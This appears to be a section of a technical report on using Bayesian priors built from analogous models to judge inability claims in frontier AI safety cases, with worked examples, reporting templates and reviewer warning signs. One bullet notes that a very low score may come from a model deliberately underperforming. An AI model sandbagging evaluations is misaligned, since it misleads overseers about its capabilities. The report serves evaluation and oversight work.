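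n₀ = 1 / (p(1 − p)s²)

where p is the success rate at the centre. In the running example, p is 31%, so 1/(p(1 − p)) is about 4.7. With s at 0.31, the prior counts for about 49 tasks. If τ is 0.6, s is 0.66 and the prior counts for only about 11.

Both figures are much lower than the 500 tasks that the five analogous models attempted between them, and medical statisticians get similar results. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial whose designers used eight earlier trials to predict how patients on a placebo would respond. The earlier trials had 513 placebo patients, but their response rates ranged from 12% to 37%, so the resulting prior was worth only 36 to 38 patients.

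When a prior isn't a bell curve, the number of test tasks it is worth depends on the method used to calculate it. For the Student's t prior in the running example, which has 3 degrees of freedom, the formulas that Neuenschwander and colleagues give for heavy-tailed priors yield about 17 tasks based on its variance, 66 based on how sharply it peaks, and 33 by their own method, which averages the sharpness over the whole distribution. They prefer their method because its results add up correctly. If a prior is worth 33 tasks and the developer runs 20 more, the combined estimate should be worth 53 on average, and the other methods they tested fail this check.

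A low estimate of a prior's effective sample size is cautious in some settings but not in others. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019) describes a method based on the mean and variance as very conservative because it gives low effective sample sizes. This is cautious in a clinical trial, where a company that undervalues its prior recruits more patients than it needs. In a safety case, the same low estimate would lead a reviewer to underestimate how strongly the prior can outweigh the test results.

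### A first test of 20 tasks

Suppose the developer runs the target on 20 of the 100 hazardous tasks, chosen at random, and it solves 12. The updated distribution (the posterior) is proportional to the prior times p¹²(1 − p)⁸, the likelihood of that result at success rate p. The table gives the exceedance probability under several priors, calculated by numerical integration.

| Prior | Effective sample size | Chance above 50% before the test | Chance above 50% after it |
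|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, τ = 0.27 | 49 | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| Bell curve, τ = 0.6 | 11 | 11% | 52% |
| Student's t | 33 | 4% | 30% |
| Mixture, 10% on the wide component | 40 | 3.3% | 23% |
| No analogous models, every success rate equally likely | 2 | 50% | 81% |

Although the target solved 60% of its tasks, under the narrowest prior the developer could still report less than a 5% chance that the target's true success rate is above 50%. That posterior is centred at 39%, close to the average of the prior centre (31%) and the observed score (60%), weighted 49 to 20. With τ at 0.6, the posterior is centred at about 50%.

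Running more tasks corrects a narrow prior slowly. If the target solved 60 of 100 tasks in total, the estimated chance that it is above the threshold would still be only about 59% with the narrow prior, compared with about 98% from the test alone.

The mixture prior adjusts itself, because the result also changes the weight w on the wide component. Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *From priors to performance*, give the formula, which in this notation is

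w′ = wZ₂ / (wZ₂ + (1 − w)Z₁)

Z₁ and Z₂ are the probabilities that the two components gave to the result before the test. The original prior gave a 1.2% chance of exactly 12 successes and the wide component gave 3.9%, so the wide component's weight rises from 10% to 26%. The exceedance probability is 4.6% if the analogy holds and 76% if it fails, and the weighted average is 23%.

This adjustment can fail if the wide component is too wide, because it then spreads its probability so thinly that it gives little to any particular result, even a surprising one. If its standard deviation were 3 instead of 1.5, its weight would rise only to 19%. If it were 10, the weight would fall to 7%, and the test would have made the developer more confident in the analogy. The wide component should cover the success rates an unusual model could plausibly have, without putting most of its probability near 0%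 and 100%.

A full Bayesian analysis also updates τ, because the target's result is evidence about how much models of this kind differ. With the half-normal prior of scale 0.5, the exceedance probability rises from 2.8% to about 26%. The 4.6% comes from treating τ as known, which was already the weakest assumption in the original estimate.

An effective sample size is an average over the results predicted by the prior. In *Quantifying Observed Prior Impact*, Jones, Trangucci and Chen (2020) distinguish the information a prior contains from its effect on the data at hand, and find that the effect can vary greatly. For example, Student's t and the mixture prior both pull the estimate strongly toward the prior's center when the target performs as expected, but much less when it doesn't. The developer should therefore report the exceedance probability with and without the analogous models, as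 in the first and last rows of the table.

### Checking whether the result contradicts the prior

Statisticians say a prior and the data conflict when the prior puts its weight on values that the data make very unlikely. The usual test is a prior predictive check, which George Box proposed in 1980. The developer calculates how often the prior, together with ordinary sampling error, would produce a result at least as surprising as the one observed.

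In the running example, the developer draws a success rate from the prior, simulates 20 tasks at that rate, and repeats this many times. The simulations produce 12 or more successes 2.0% of the time with the narrow prior and 8% of the time with the wider one (τ = 0.6). The test result therefore counts strongly against the narrow prior but fits the wider one reasonably well.

The predictions have to come from the prior alone. Some software compares the data with predictions from the posterior, which has already adjusted to the data. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) points out that the resulting probabilities are poorly calibrated, so it is hard to tell which should count as surprising.

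A small test often misses a real conflict. If the developer investigates any result with a probability below 5%, the cutoff under the narrow prior is 11 successes. A target with a true success rate of 50% would reach 11 only 41% of the time. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence that the target resembles the other models.

Once there is a conflict, *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) considers it wrong to carry on with the same prior unless the data are certain to overwhelm it. Twenty tasks can't overwhelm a prior worth 49. The developer's first job is to find the cause, because the remedy depends on it:

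- The target may have seen the tasks or their answers during training. In that case the score is wrong, and the developer needs new tasks.
- The target may have had better tools or a larger budget than the analogous models. The developer can rerun one or two of those models under the new conditions and set the prior again.
- The 20 tasks may have been easier than the other 80. The analogous models' results on the same tasks will show this.
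- The target may really be different, for instance because of a new training method. The developer then has to discount the analogous models or drop them.

A very low score also needs investigating, though the developer may welcome it, because a broken tool or a model that is deliberately underperforming would look the same as a weak model. Under the narrow prior, the target has a 1.5% chance of solving one task or none, which makes that result slightly more surprising than solving 12.

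### Discounting the analogous models

A power prior reduces the influence of earlier data by raising their likelihood to a power a₀ between 0 and 1. A value of 1 counts the data in full, and 0 ignores them. In the running example, a₀ multiplies the effective sample size of the bell-curve prior and divides its variance. The table shows the effect of a₀ when the target has solved 12 of 20 tasks.

| a₀ | Effective sample size | Chance above 50% before the test | Chance above 50% after it |
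|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| 0.5 | 25 | 3.0% | 23% |
| 0.25 | 12 | 9% | 48% |

How large a₀ should be has long been an open question. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, a single-author preprint, derives a formula for the value that best predicts the new data:

a₀ = d / (2N₀D + d)

Here N₀ is the number of earlier observations and d is the number of parameters, which is 1 for a success rate. D measures how much the two sources differ. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount, in natural logarithms, by which the earlier data fit their own distribution better than the new one. If the sources differ at all, the earlier data count as at most d/(2D) observations, however large N₀ is.

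This limit is severe when the target's true success rate is near the threshold, which is the possibility the safety case has to rule out. Suppose the developer pools the five models, which gives a success rate of 31%. If the target's true rate is 35%, the pooled results are worth at most about 140 tasks run on the target itself. If the true rate is 40%, they are worth at most 29 tasks, and if it is 50%, at most 7.

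A developer can't calculate D without knowing the target's success rate, but it can calculate a₀ for a target at the threshold and use that as a pessimistic setting. The setting needn't be exact, since Reznik finds that missing the best a₀ by a factor of two reduces predictive accuracy only slightly. He also shows that giving all the earlier data reduced weight works better than using a random part of it at full weight. This doesn't justify keeping a model that the developer has good reason to exclude.

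Analysts can instead give a₀ its own prior and estimate it from the data, using a normalized power prior. However, *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (Shen, 2023) proves that for a common class of models, the estimate converges to zero if the old and new data differ at all, and doesn't converge to one even when they are fully compatible. Reznik thinks only the second result is a defect. As the earlier data set grows, the correct value of a₀ does fall to zero, while the number of observations the earlier data count as approaches the limit above.

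The developer should choose a₀ before seeing the score, as it does with the inclusion rule for the analogous models. Counting the five models in full gives 4.6% and dropping them gives 81%, so a developer that chooses a₀ after seeing the score could pick the value that gives the result it wants.

Several methods use the new results to set the discount automatically. Chen and colleagues distinguish these from priors that the analyst can specify completely in advance, such as the mixture prior. With such a prior, new data affect the answer only through an ordinary Bayesian update. They note that regulators find it useful when a company can fix the whole prior before the trial, and a safety reviewer has the same reason to prefer this.

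A developer can also choose a fallback prior in advance. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) describes preparing a series of progressively weaker priors before seeing the data, then moving through the series until the conflict disappears. For example, the developer might commit to using the narrow prior if the predictive probability is above 5%, and an a₀ of 0.25 otherwise. With 12 successes the predictive probability is 2.0%, so the developer uses the weaker prior, the exceedance probability is 48%, and the inability claim fails. This rule uses the same result both to choose the prior and to update it, but a reviewer can at least simulate how often it would lead to a wrong conclusion.

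### Correcting predicted scores with a few real tests

The methods so far use the analogous models to estimate how capable the target is. Another approach uses them only to estimate which tasks are hard, then estimates the target's capability from its own results. With this approach, a poor analogy makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues (2026), in *CollabEval*, a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, start with a table of results that has one row for each model and one column for each task. Older models have nearly complete rows. The evaluator runs the new model on a random selection of tasks, and an algorithm predicts its other results from patterns in the table. The predicted results don't replace the missing ones directly. Their only use is to correct the average of the real results:

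estimate = (average real result on the tested tasks) − [(average prediction on the tested tasks) − (average prediction on all tasks)]

Suppose the algorithm predicts that the target will solve 38% of its 20 tasks but 31% of all 100. The 20 tasks are apparently seven points easier than the full set, so the estimate falls from 60% to 53%. If every prediction were 15 points too low, both averages would be too low by the same amount and the error would cancel. To avoid biasing the correction, the algorithm predicts each tested task without using the new models' results on it.

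BenchPress's predictions also improved a good deal when they used a few of a model's own scores, but the paper reported its predictions without this correction. When Fisch and colleagues tested uncorrected predictions for comparison, the predictions could have larger errors than the simple average of the real results, and their intervals contained the true score too rarely.

On five benchmarks, CollabEval narrowed the confidence intervals for a model's score by more than 20% on average when the model had attempted only a small share of the tasks. An evaluator who would otherwise need to run 60% of the tasks could get the same precision with about 45%. Narrowing an interval by 20% is roughly equivalent to running 50% more tasks, so 20 tasks would give about the same precision as 31.

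Fisch and colleagues prove that the intervals have the right coverage in large samples even if the predictions are poor, and that with a further adjustment they are no wider than ordinary intervals. In their experiments, coverage quickly came close to the intended 90%, even with a fairly small share of the tasks. But 10% of MMLU, one of the five benchmarks, is about 1,400 questions, so these results are weak evidence about a test of 20 tasks. The savings shrank when there were fewer older models, and were smallest when those models were the lowest scorers. A developer testing a new flagship against five weaker predecessors can expect to save less than 20%.

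A related method, prediction-powered inference, helps when tests are slow to mark. An expert may need an hour to judge whether a model's answer to a question about a pathogen would really help someone, while a language model can mark thousands of answers quickly but with errors. The method averages the language model's marks and corrects that average using a small sample of answers that experts have also marked. With only 20 to 40 expert marks, however, the correction is very uncertain.

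*Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) presents GREPPI, a method that reduces this uncertainty by using other, related tests to learn how cheap marks relate to human ones. GREPPI uses that relationship to predict human marks from the cheap ones, then corrects the result using human marks from the test in question. The correction removes the bias even if the cheap marker behaves differently on this test. For a safety case, the related tests could be the same questions answered by the analogous models.

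The researchers tried GREPPI on 72 comparisons of how language models answered election questions for different kinds of user, with human marks for 40 pairs of answers in each. It gave narrower intervals than methods that treated each comparison separately. Because people had marked only some of the pairs, the researchers couldn't check whether those intervals contained the true values. They could check this in a simulation where a language model stood in for the human markers. With small samples, every method's intervals missed the true value too often. The cause was a common step called power tuning, which uses the same few marks to decide how much weight to give the automated marker. Leaving that step out improved coverage and reduced accuracy only slightly.

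Emmenegger and colleagues also prove that in large samples, related tests can improve on the power-tuned method only if the relationship between cheap and human marks is curved. If the cheap marker is too generous by a constant amount, the existing correction handles it. A marker that only passes or fails each answer gives two possible marks, so a straight line always fits the relationship. To benefit from the related tests, a developer would need a cheap marker that gives graded scores.

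### Choosing the first tasks

The most informative tasks to run first are those on which a target that resembles the analogous models would perform most differently from one that doesn't. Suppose that none of the five models solved a group of tasks. A target that resembles the models might solve 5% of those tasks, while a target for which the analogy fails might solve 40%. Each solved task then multiplies the odds that the analogy fails by 0.40/0.05, or 8, and each unsolved task multiplies them by 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63.

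If the target solves three of ten such tasks, the weight on the wide component of the mixture prior rises from 10% to about 70%, and the exceedance probability rises from 3.3% to at least 20%. If it solves none, the weight falls to about 0.1%. Tasks of middling difficulty are less informative. If a like target might solve 50% of them and an unlike target 65%, an unlike target would typically solve six or seven out of ten, which would raise the weight only to between 11% and 19%.

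These calculations treat the ten tasks as independent. If they all depend on one skill, such as writing a particular kind of exploit, three successes may be little more evidence than one, and a single success raises the weight only to 47%. The developer should choose tasks that need different skills. It should also write down the 5% and the 40% before testing, because a reviewer can argue about those numbers but can't easily check them afterwards.

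Hand-picked tasks give a biased estimate of the overall success rate. A target that solves 30% of the hardest tasks will probably solve far more than 30% of the full set. CollabEval's guarantees also depend on choosing tasks at random. Fisch and colleagues compared it with a method that selects a small set of representative tasks, and that method doesn't provide a valid confidence interval.

A developer that can run only 30 tasks could therefore split them into two batches. The first should be ten tasks that no analogous model solved, to test the analogy and update the weight on the wide component. The second would be twenty tasks drawn at random from the other 90, to update the estimate of the success rate, with the two groups weighted by their share of the full set. If the target solves several of the ten hard tasks, the analogous models' results no longer support the inability claim, and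 the developer should test the target on all 100 tasks before relying on any estimate.

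## Reporting the prior so that a reviewer can check it

The five scores in the running example give exceedance probabilities from 0.4% to 12%, depending on how the developer treats τ and how large a budget it expects users to have. A reviewer who sees only one of these figures can't tell which choices produced it. The developer should therefore report the choices too, in enough detail that someone else could repeat the calculation and change one assumption at a time.

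### What the report should contain

The left column of the table lists what an adequate report contains, and the right column fills in each item for the sixth model. The scores, the rejected model and the staff roles are fictional.

| Item | Entry for the running example |
|---|---|
| Property and threshold | Success rate on 100 named hazardous tasks. The inability claim fails above 50%, and the safety case tolerates a 5% chance of that. |
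| Conditions covered | The tools used in the tests, and up to 100 million tokens per task. The estimate doesn't cover fine-tuning by users. |
| Reason for not testing the target | It is still in training. A first test of 20 tasks will follow. |
| Analogous models | Five, which solved 22%, 27%, 30%, 35% and 41% of the tasks with 1 million tokens per task. Each score has a standard error of 4 to 5 points. |
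| Rejected models | One, which solved 44% with a web browser that the others and the target lack. |
| Scale and statistical model | Hierarchical model in log-odds. Half-normal prior for τ with scale 0.5. A wide component (standard deviation 1.5) has 10% of the weight. |
| Centre | 31% from the scores, raised to 38% for larger token budgets. |
| Spread | Standard deviation of 0.66 in log-odds, split by source in the next table. |
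| Quantiles | 5th percentile 19%, median 38%, 90th percentile 55%, 95th percentile 62%, 99th percentile 82%. |
| Exceedance probability | 17% |
| Back-test | Forecasts for the two most recent analogous models. Both scored higher than forecast, one of them above its 95% interval. |
| Who judged what, and when | The head of evaluations wrote the inclusion rule, and a statistician chose the prior for τ, before either saw the scores. The safety team chose the budget range and the 10% weight afterwards. |
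| Causes for revision | New tools, further training, a larger budget, results from another similar model, or a target that solves three of ten tasks that none of the five solved. |
| Conclusion | The evidence doesn't support the inability claim, because 17% is above 5%. |

The quantiles show that the target has more than a one-in-ten chance of being above the threshold. A report that gave only the median would look reassuring, because the median is 12 points below the threshold.

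The developer had a good reason to reject the model with the browser, but adding it to the other five would raise the simple bell-curve figure from 0.4% to 2.2%. A reviewer can see this only if the report includes the rejected model's score.

The next table splits the spread into its sources. Each row adds one source to those above it.

| Source of uncertainty | Basis | Standard deviation so far | Chance above 50% so far |
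|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between models, with τ at 0.27 | The five scores | 0.27 | 0.1% |
| Error in the average of five models | The five scores | 0.31 | 0.4% |
| Error in τ | Half-normal prior, updated with the scores | 0.41 | 2.8% |
| Larger token budgets, including the upward shift | Published gains and judgement | 0.49 | 14% |
| Failure of the analogy | Judgement | 0.66 | 17% |

Only the first two rows rest on the five scores alone. The other three raise the exceedance probability from 0.4% to 17%, so a reviewer should spend most of their time on them. The allowance for larger budgets adds the most, so it is the first to replace with measured gains. The order of the rows partly determines the size of each step but doesn't affect the total.

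The back-test fits this breakdown fairly well. Its errors imply a standard deviation of about 0.45, compared with 0.41 for the prior before the allowance for larger budgets. The back-test couldn't measure that allowance because every model had the same budget.

### Finding the tipping point

A sensitivity analysis changes an assumption and recalculates the result. It is most useful when it also gives the tipping point, the value of the assumption at which the decision changes.

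Suppose the developer had stopped at the bell-curve figure of 0.4%. For a given τ, the target's variance is τ² plus (τ² + 0.048)/5, the variance of the average. The claim meets the 5% limit if the threshold is at least 1.645 standard deviations above the centre, and the 1% limit if it is at least 2.326 above. The threshold is 0.82 above the centre in log-odds, so the standard deviation must be at most 0.50 for the 5% limit and 0.35 for the 1% limit. Solving for τ gives tipping points of about 0.45 and 0.31.

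| τ | Chance above 50% | Limit of 5% | Limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.03% | Passes | Passes |
| 0.27 (estimate) | 0.4% | Passes | Passes |
| 0.31 | 1.0% | Passes | Tipping point |
| 0.35 | 1.9% | Passes | Fails |
| 0.45 | 5.2% | Just past the tipping point | Fails |
| 0.60 | 11% | Fails | Fails |

The 0.4% is below the 1% limit, but the claim would fail if τ were only 15% larger than its estimate, and five scores can't rule that out. Five scores would be at least this close together about half the time if τ were 0.31, and about a quarter of the time if it were 0.45. Under the half-normal prior of scale 0.5, updated with the scores, τ has a 44% chance of being above 0.31 and a 20% chance of being above 0.45.

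Two developers can report the same probability based on very different evidence. A developer with 40 analogous models centred at 33%, and the same estimate of τ as the developer with five models, would also report 0.4%. Its interval for τ would run from about 0.18 to 0.39, and even at 0.39 the exceedance probability would be about 3%, so its claim would pass at 5% across the whole interval. The developer with five models has an interval for τ from zero to 0.97, so its claim could easily fail.

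A tipping point also gives someone who knows the models a specific value to judge. At a τ of 0.45, half of all pairs of models would differ by more than the gap between 31% and 40%.

The claim also fails if the centre of the prior rises far enough. With the spread at 0.31, it fails the 5% limit once the centre rises from 31% to about 38%, a shift of 0.31 in log-odds, and it fails the 1% limit at about 33%. The estimated gain from a tenfold larger token budget was 0.34, which is enough by itself to make the claim fail both limits.

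Testing each assumption separately can make a claim look stronger than it is, because several assumptions can be slightly wrong at once. The table therefore varies τ and the centre together.

| | Centre at 31% | Centre raised by 0.17, to 34% | Centre raised by 0.34, to 38% |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.27 | 0.4% | 1.8% | 6% |
| τ = 0.35 | 1.9% | 5.1% | 11% |
| τ = 0.45 | 5.2% | 10% | 17% |

Raising either τ to 0.35 or the centre to 34% leaves the claim within the 5% limit, but raising both makes it exceed the limit. A developer should therefore report at least one table like this for the two assumptions that matter most.

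### What carries over from medicine and psychology

Other fields already have written guidance on reporting priors. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft with nonbinding recommendations, covers trials whose main analysis is Bayesian, including trials that borrow results from earlier ones. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, argues that the draft's central message goes well beyond permission to use Bayesian methods, because companies also have to give explicit criteria for success, justify their priors and make their computations open to review.

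FDA wants a company to explain why it needs to borrow, including whether a trial without borrowing would be feasible. An AI developer should explain the same in a safety case. If the developer could test the target in a week, having five similar models is a poor reason to skip the test.

FDA also asks companies to write their criteria for including sources before they search, to describe every source they excluded and why, and to explain how they avoided selecting favourable results. It notes that a company can benefit from settling its borrowing method before it sees the results it will borrow. The same practices apply directly to choosing analogous models.

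If earlier trials measured or analysed the outcome differently, FDA suggests reanalysing their data with the new trial's method. It generally wants data on individual patients, which make this possible. A developer can likewise keep the results for each task and rerun older models under the conditions the safety case covers. FDA warns that reanalysing completed studies can exploit lucky results. A developer would make the equivalent mistake by running an older model twice and reporting only the lower score.

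To show how much a prior influences the result, the FDA recommends reporting the prior's effective sample size over the whole range of plausible outcomes, and suggests comparing it with the size of the new trial. The narrow prior in the running example has an effective sample size of 49 tasks. It supplies all of the information before any test, and would still supply 71% after a test of 20 tasks.

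FDA's usual criterion for success is a probability above *c* that the effect is larger than *a*, and the company has to justify both numbers. For the inability claim, the corresponding numbers are the tolerated 5% and the 50% threshold. Neither of the two Gemini model cards gave an equivalent of the 5%.

Some of FDA's advice is less useful here because it is written for trials, which always produce new data. Methods that borrow less from earlier data when new results disagree with it can't help until somebody tests the target. FDA's sceptical priors are also unsuitable because they give less weight to large treatment effects, whereas a sceptic about an inability claim should give more weight to high success rates.

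Kruschke (2021), in *Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines*, offers a checklist for reporting Bayesian analyses. It covers the model and its prior, the computation, the resulting distribution, any decision, the sensitivity analysis and reproducibility. He cites a review of 99 applied articles in which 56% didn't report the settings of their priors and 88% didn't test how sensitive their results were to the priors.

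His advice to report the distribution separately from the decision is especially useful for safety cases. People can agree on how likely the target is to be above the threshold and still disagree about how much risk to accept. If the developer gives quantiles and exceedance probabilities for several thresholds, a regulator with a stricter limit can apply it without redoing the analysis.

When analysts choose between two hypotheses, Kruschke also recommends that they report a kind of tipping point, the minimum prior probability that the winning hypothesis needed for the data to settle the choice. He accepts that nobody can vary every constant in a prior. His own example has 27 for only six parameters, so he advises varying those that a reasonable sceptic would question.

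Tail probabilities need more care to compute, because most Bayesian software draws random samples from the distribution and few of them fall in the tail. Kruschke recommends the equivalent of at least 10,000 independent draws for stable limits on one common type of interval. If the probability of exceeding a threshold is 0.4%, about 40 of those draws will exceed it, which gives the estimate a relative error of around 16%; with 1,000 draws, only about four will. The developer should report the number of draws and supply code that runs on someone else's computer.

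Kruschke assumes that researchers honestly report all their relevant data and analyses, and he says his guidelines aren't designed to prevent selective reporting. A safety case therefore also needs the FDA's rules on selection.

### Placing the estimate in the argument

The estimate supports one claim in a larger argument, and that argument can fail for reasons that no calculation would reveal. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem by applying Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, to an inability argument about cyber misuse.

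In Assurance 2.0, the developer first builds a logically sound argument from evidence to claim. Then it looks for defeaters, which are specific doubts about parts of the argument, and tries to answer them. Finally it records the doubts that remain and decides whether they are small enough to accept.

Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types of defeater. Each one calls for a different response in the running example:

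- A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself, such as the target solving 12 of its first 20 tasks. The developer updates the prior with the result.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the quality of the evidence. If the five models had too few tokens to show what they can do, the developer reruns some of them, or shifts and widens the prior.
- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but denies that it supports the claim. If the target had a new kind of training, the five scores may reveal little about it, and the developer puts more weight on the wide component or drops the analogy.

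The report should list each defeater beside the term in the prior that accounts for it. Some defeaters will have no such term. In the running example, no term covers fine-tuning by users, so the developer has to record it as a residual doubt. Under Assurance 2.0, a residual doubt must be minor. This one isn't, even if the exceedance probability is low, because an inability argument also has to hold for modified versions of the model.

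Barrett and colleagues also recommend writing out the assumption that makes each step of an argument valid. Here, estimating a sixth model's capabilities from five scores assumes that the models are exchangeable after the stated adjustments, and a reviewer can reject that assumption without doing any arithmetic.

The claim "the target can't do the harmful thing" leaves it unclear where the 5% belongs. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that anyone who wants to argue for a probability should make it part of the claim. The developer would then claim that the target has at most a 5% chance of being above the threshold. A reviewer's confidence in the argument for that claim is a separate matter, and multiplying the two numbers would conflate them.

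Combining confidence across a whole argument is difficult. Barrett and colleagues found that 95% confidence in a safety case fragment with only seven components required about 99.3% confidence in each component. If doubt about one component were 2.8%, doubt about each of the other six would have to be below 0.4%. Their calculation assumes that the components are independent and must all be true, and they note that several separate arguments for the same claim might do better. Bloomfield and Rushby attach little meaning to the absolute confidence values and use them mainly to compare arguments. In a study that Barrett and colleagues cite, practitioners were more sceptical still. Only one of the 19 interviewed had a positive view of quantitative methods, and 13 had negative views.

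Barrett and colleagues used a panel of 50 simulated experts, all played by the language model GPT-4o-mini, to estimate probabilities for defeaters. On 100 general forecasting questions, the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasts they compared it with. It gave a probability of 68%, plus or minus 5 points, to the doubt that aggregated test scores miss a model's real capabilities. The 5 points measure how much the answer varied over ten runs of the same procedure, so they show that the result is repeatable but not that it is correct. A developer that reports a figure like this should state what the margin measures.

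Barrett and colleagues recommend explicitly assigning outsiders to find flaws in the safety case. The tipping points would be a good place to start, since they show which assumptions have the least room for error.

### What the EU's Model Reports require

Developers can report much of this information in their Model Reports under the EU's Code of Practice. Under Commitment 7, a developer sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model covered by the Code's safety chapter. The chapter (Samwald and colleagues) also requires each developer to define measurable risk tiers, usually based on capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. Most Model Reports will therefore contain something close to an inability claim.

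Several requirements match the template. The developer has to:

- justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it used;
- state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would stop holding;
- describe how it decided to proceed;
- give all relevant test results, with the methods of scoring and elicitation;
- supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

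The Code is much less specific about uncertainty. Commitment 7 explicitly mentions uncertainty only about how people will use the model and build it into other systems. It doesn't call for an interval around a capability score or the probability that the model is above a tier. Elsewhere, Samwald and colleagues let developers express risk in a single word, such as "moderate".

The safety margin must account for uncertainty, including later gains in capability, under-elicitation and how accurate similar assessments have been. These three factors correspond closely to the upward shift, the extra variance and the back-test, but the Code gives no unit for the margin. A developer could supply one by requiring the 95th percentile of the prior to be below the threshold, which is the same as tolerating a 5% exceedance probability. In the running example the 95th percentile is 62%, so the claim would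 fail.

Developers must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached. They may give this estimate as a range or a probability distribution, and they must explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind it. The Code is therefore more explicit about uncertainty over the date of a future model than over the capability of the one about to be released.

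Timing limits what a reviewer can do with the report. FDA asks companies to submit their priors while they are still designing the trial, so that it can object. The AI Office may receive a Model Report only on the day of release. If it considers that the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept the report up to 15 business days late, provided that an interim report with the justification and safety margins arrives on time. By the time a reviewer finds a mistake in the prior, the model may already be in use.

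Developers must also keep a record of their key decisions, which would include who made each judgement and when, and show it to the AI Office on request. Lee and colleagues propose a registry where oversight bodies could compare verified safety cases and trace changes between versions. If the registry stored each prior alongside the target's later test results, developers could also use it to estimate τ and to run back-tests on far more models than any one company has.

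### Warning signs

A reviewer without time to repeat the whole calculation can still find the most serious faults by asking a few questions. The figures in the last column use the simple bell-curve estimate of 0.4%.

| Warning sign | Question to ask | What the answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The developer presents an interval for the average model as an interval for the target | How wide would the interval be with 100 analogous models? | If it would shrink almost to nothing, it describes the average. |
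| The developer chose the analogous models after seeing their scores | Who wrote the inclusion rule, when, and what is the result with the rejected models included? | Adding the one rejected model raises 0.4% to 2.2%. |
| The spread has no source | Which data or whose judgement produced it, and what happens if it is twice as large? | Doubling τ raises 0.4% to about 8%. |
| The developer reports a wide interval but bases its decision on the centre | Would the decision change if the upper end were 20 points lower? | If not, the interval had no effect on the decision. |
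| Every known difference makes the target stronger, but the developer only widened the prior | Which of these differences could make the target weaker than expected? | If none could, the centre should be higher. |
| Near-copies count as separate models | How many separate training runs do the scores represent? | If there are fewer runs than scores, the exceedance probability is probably too low. |
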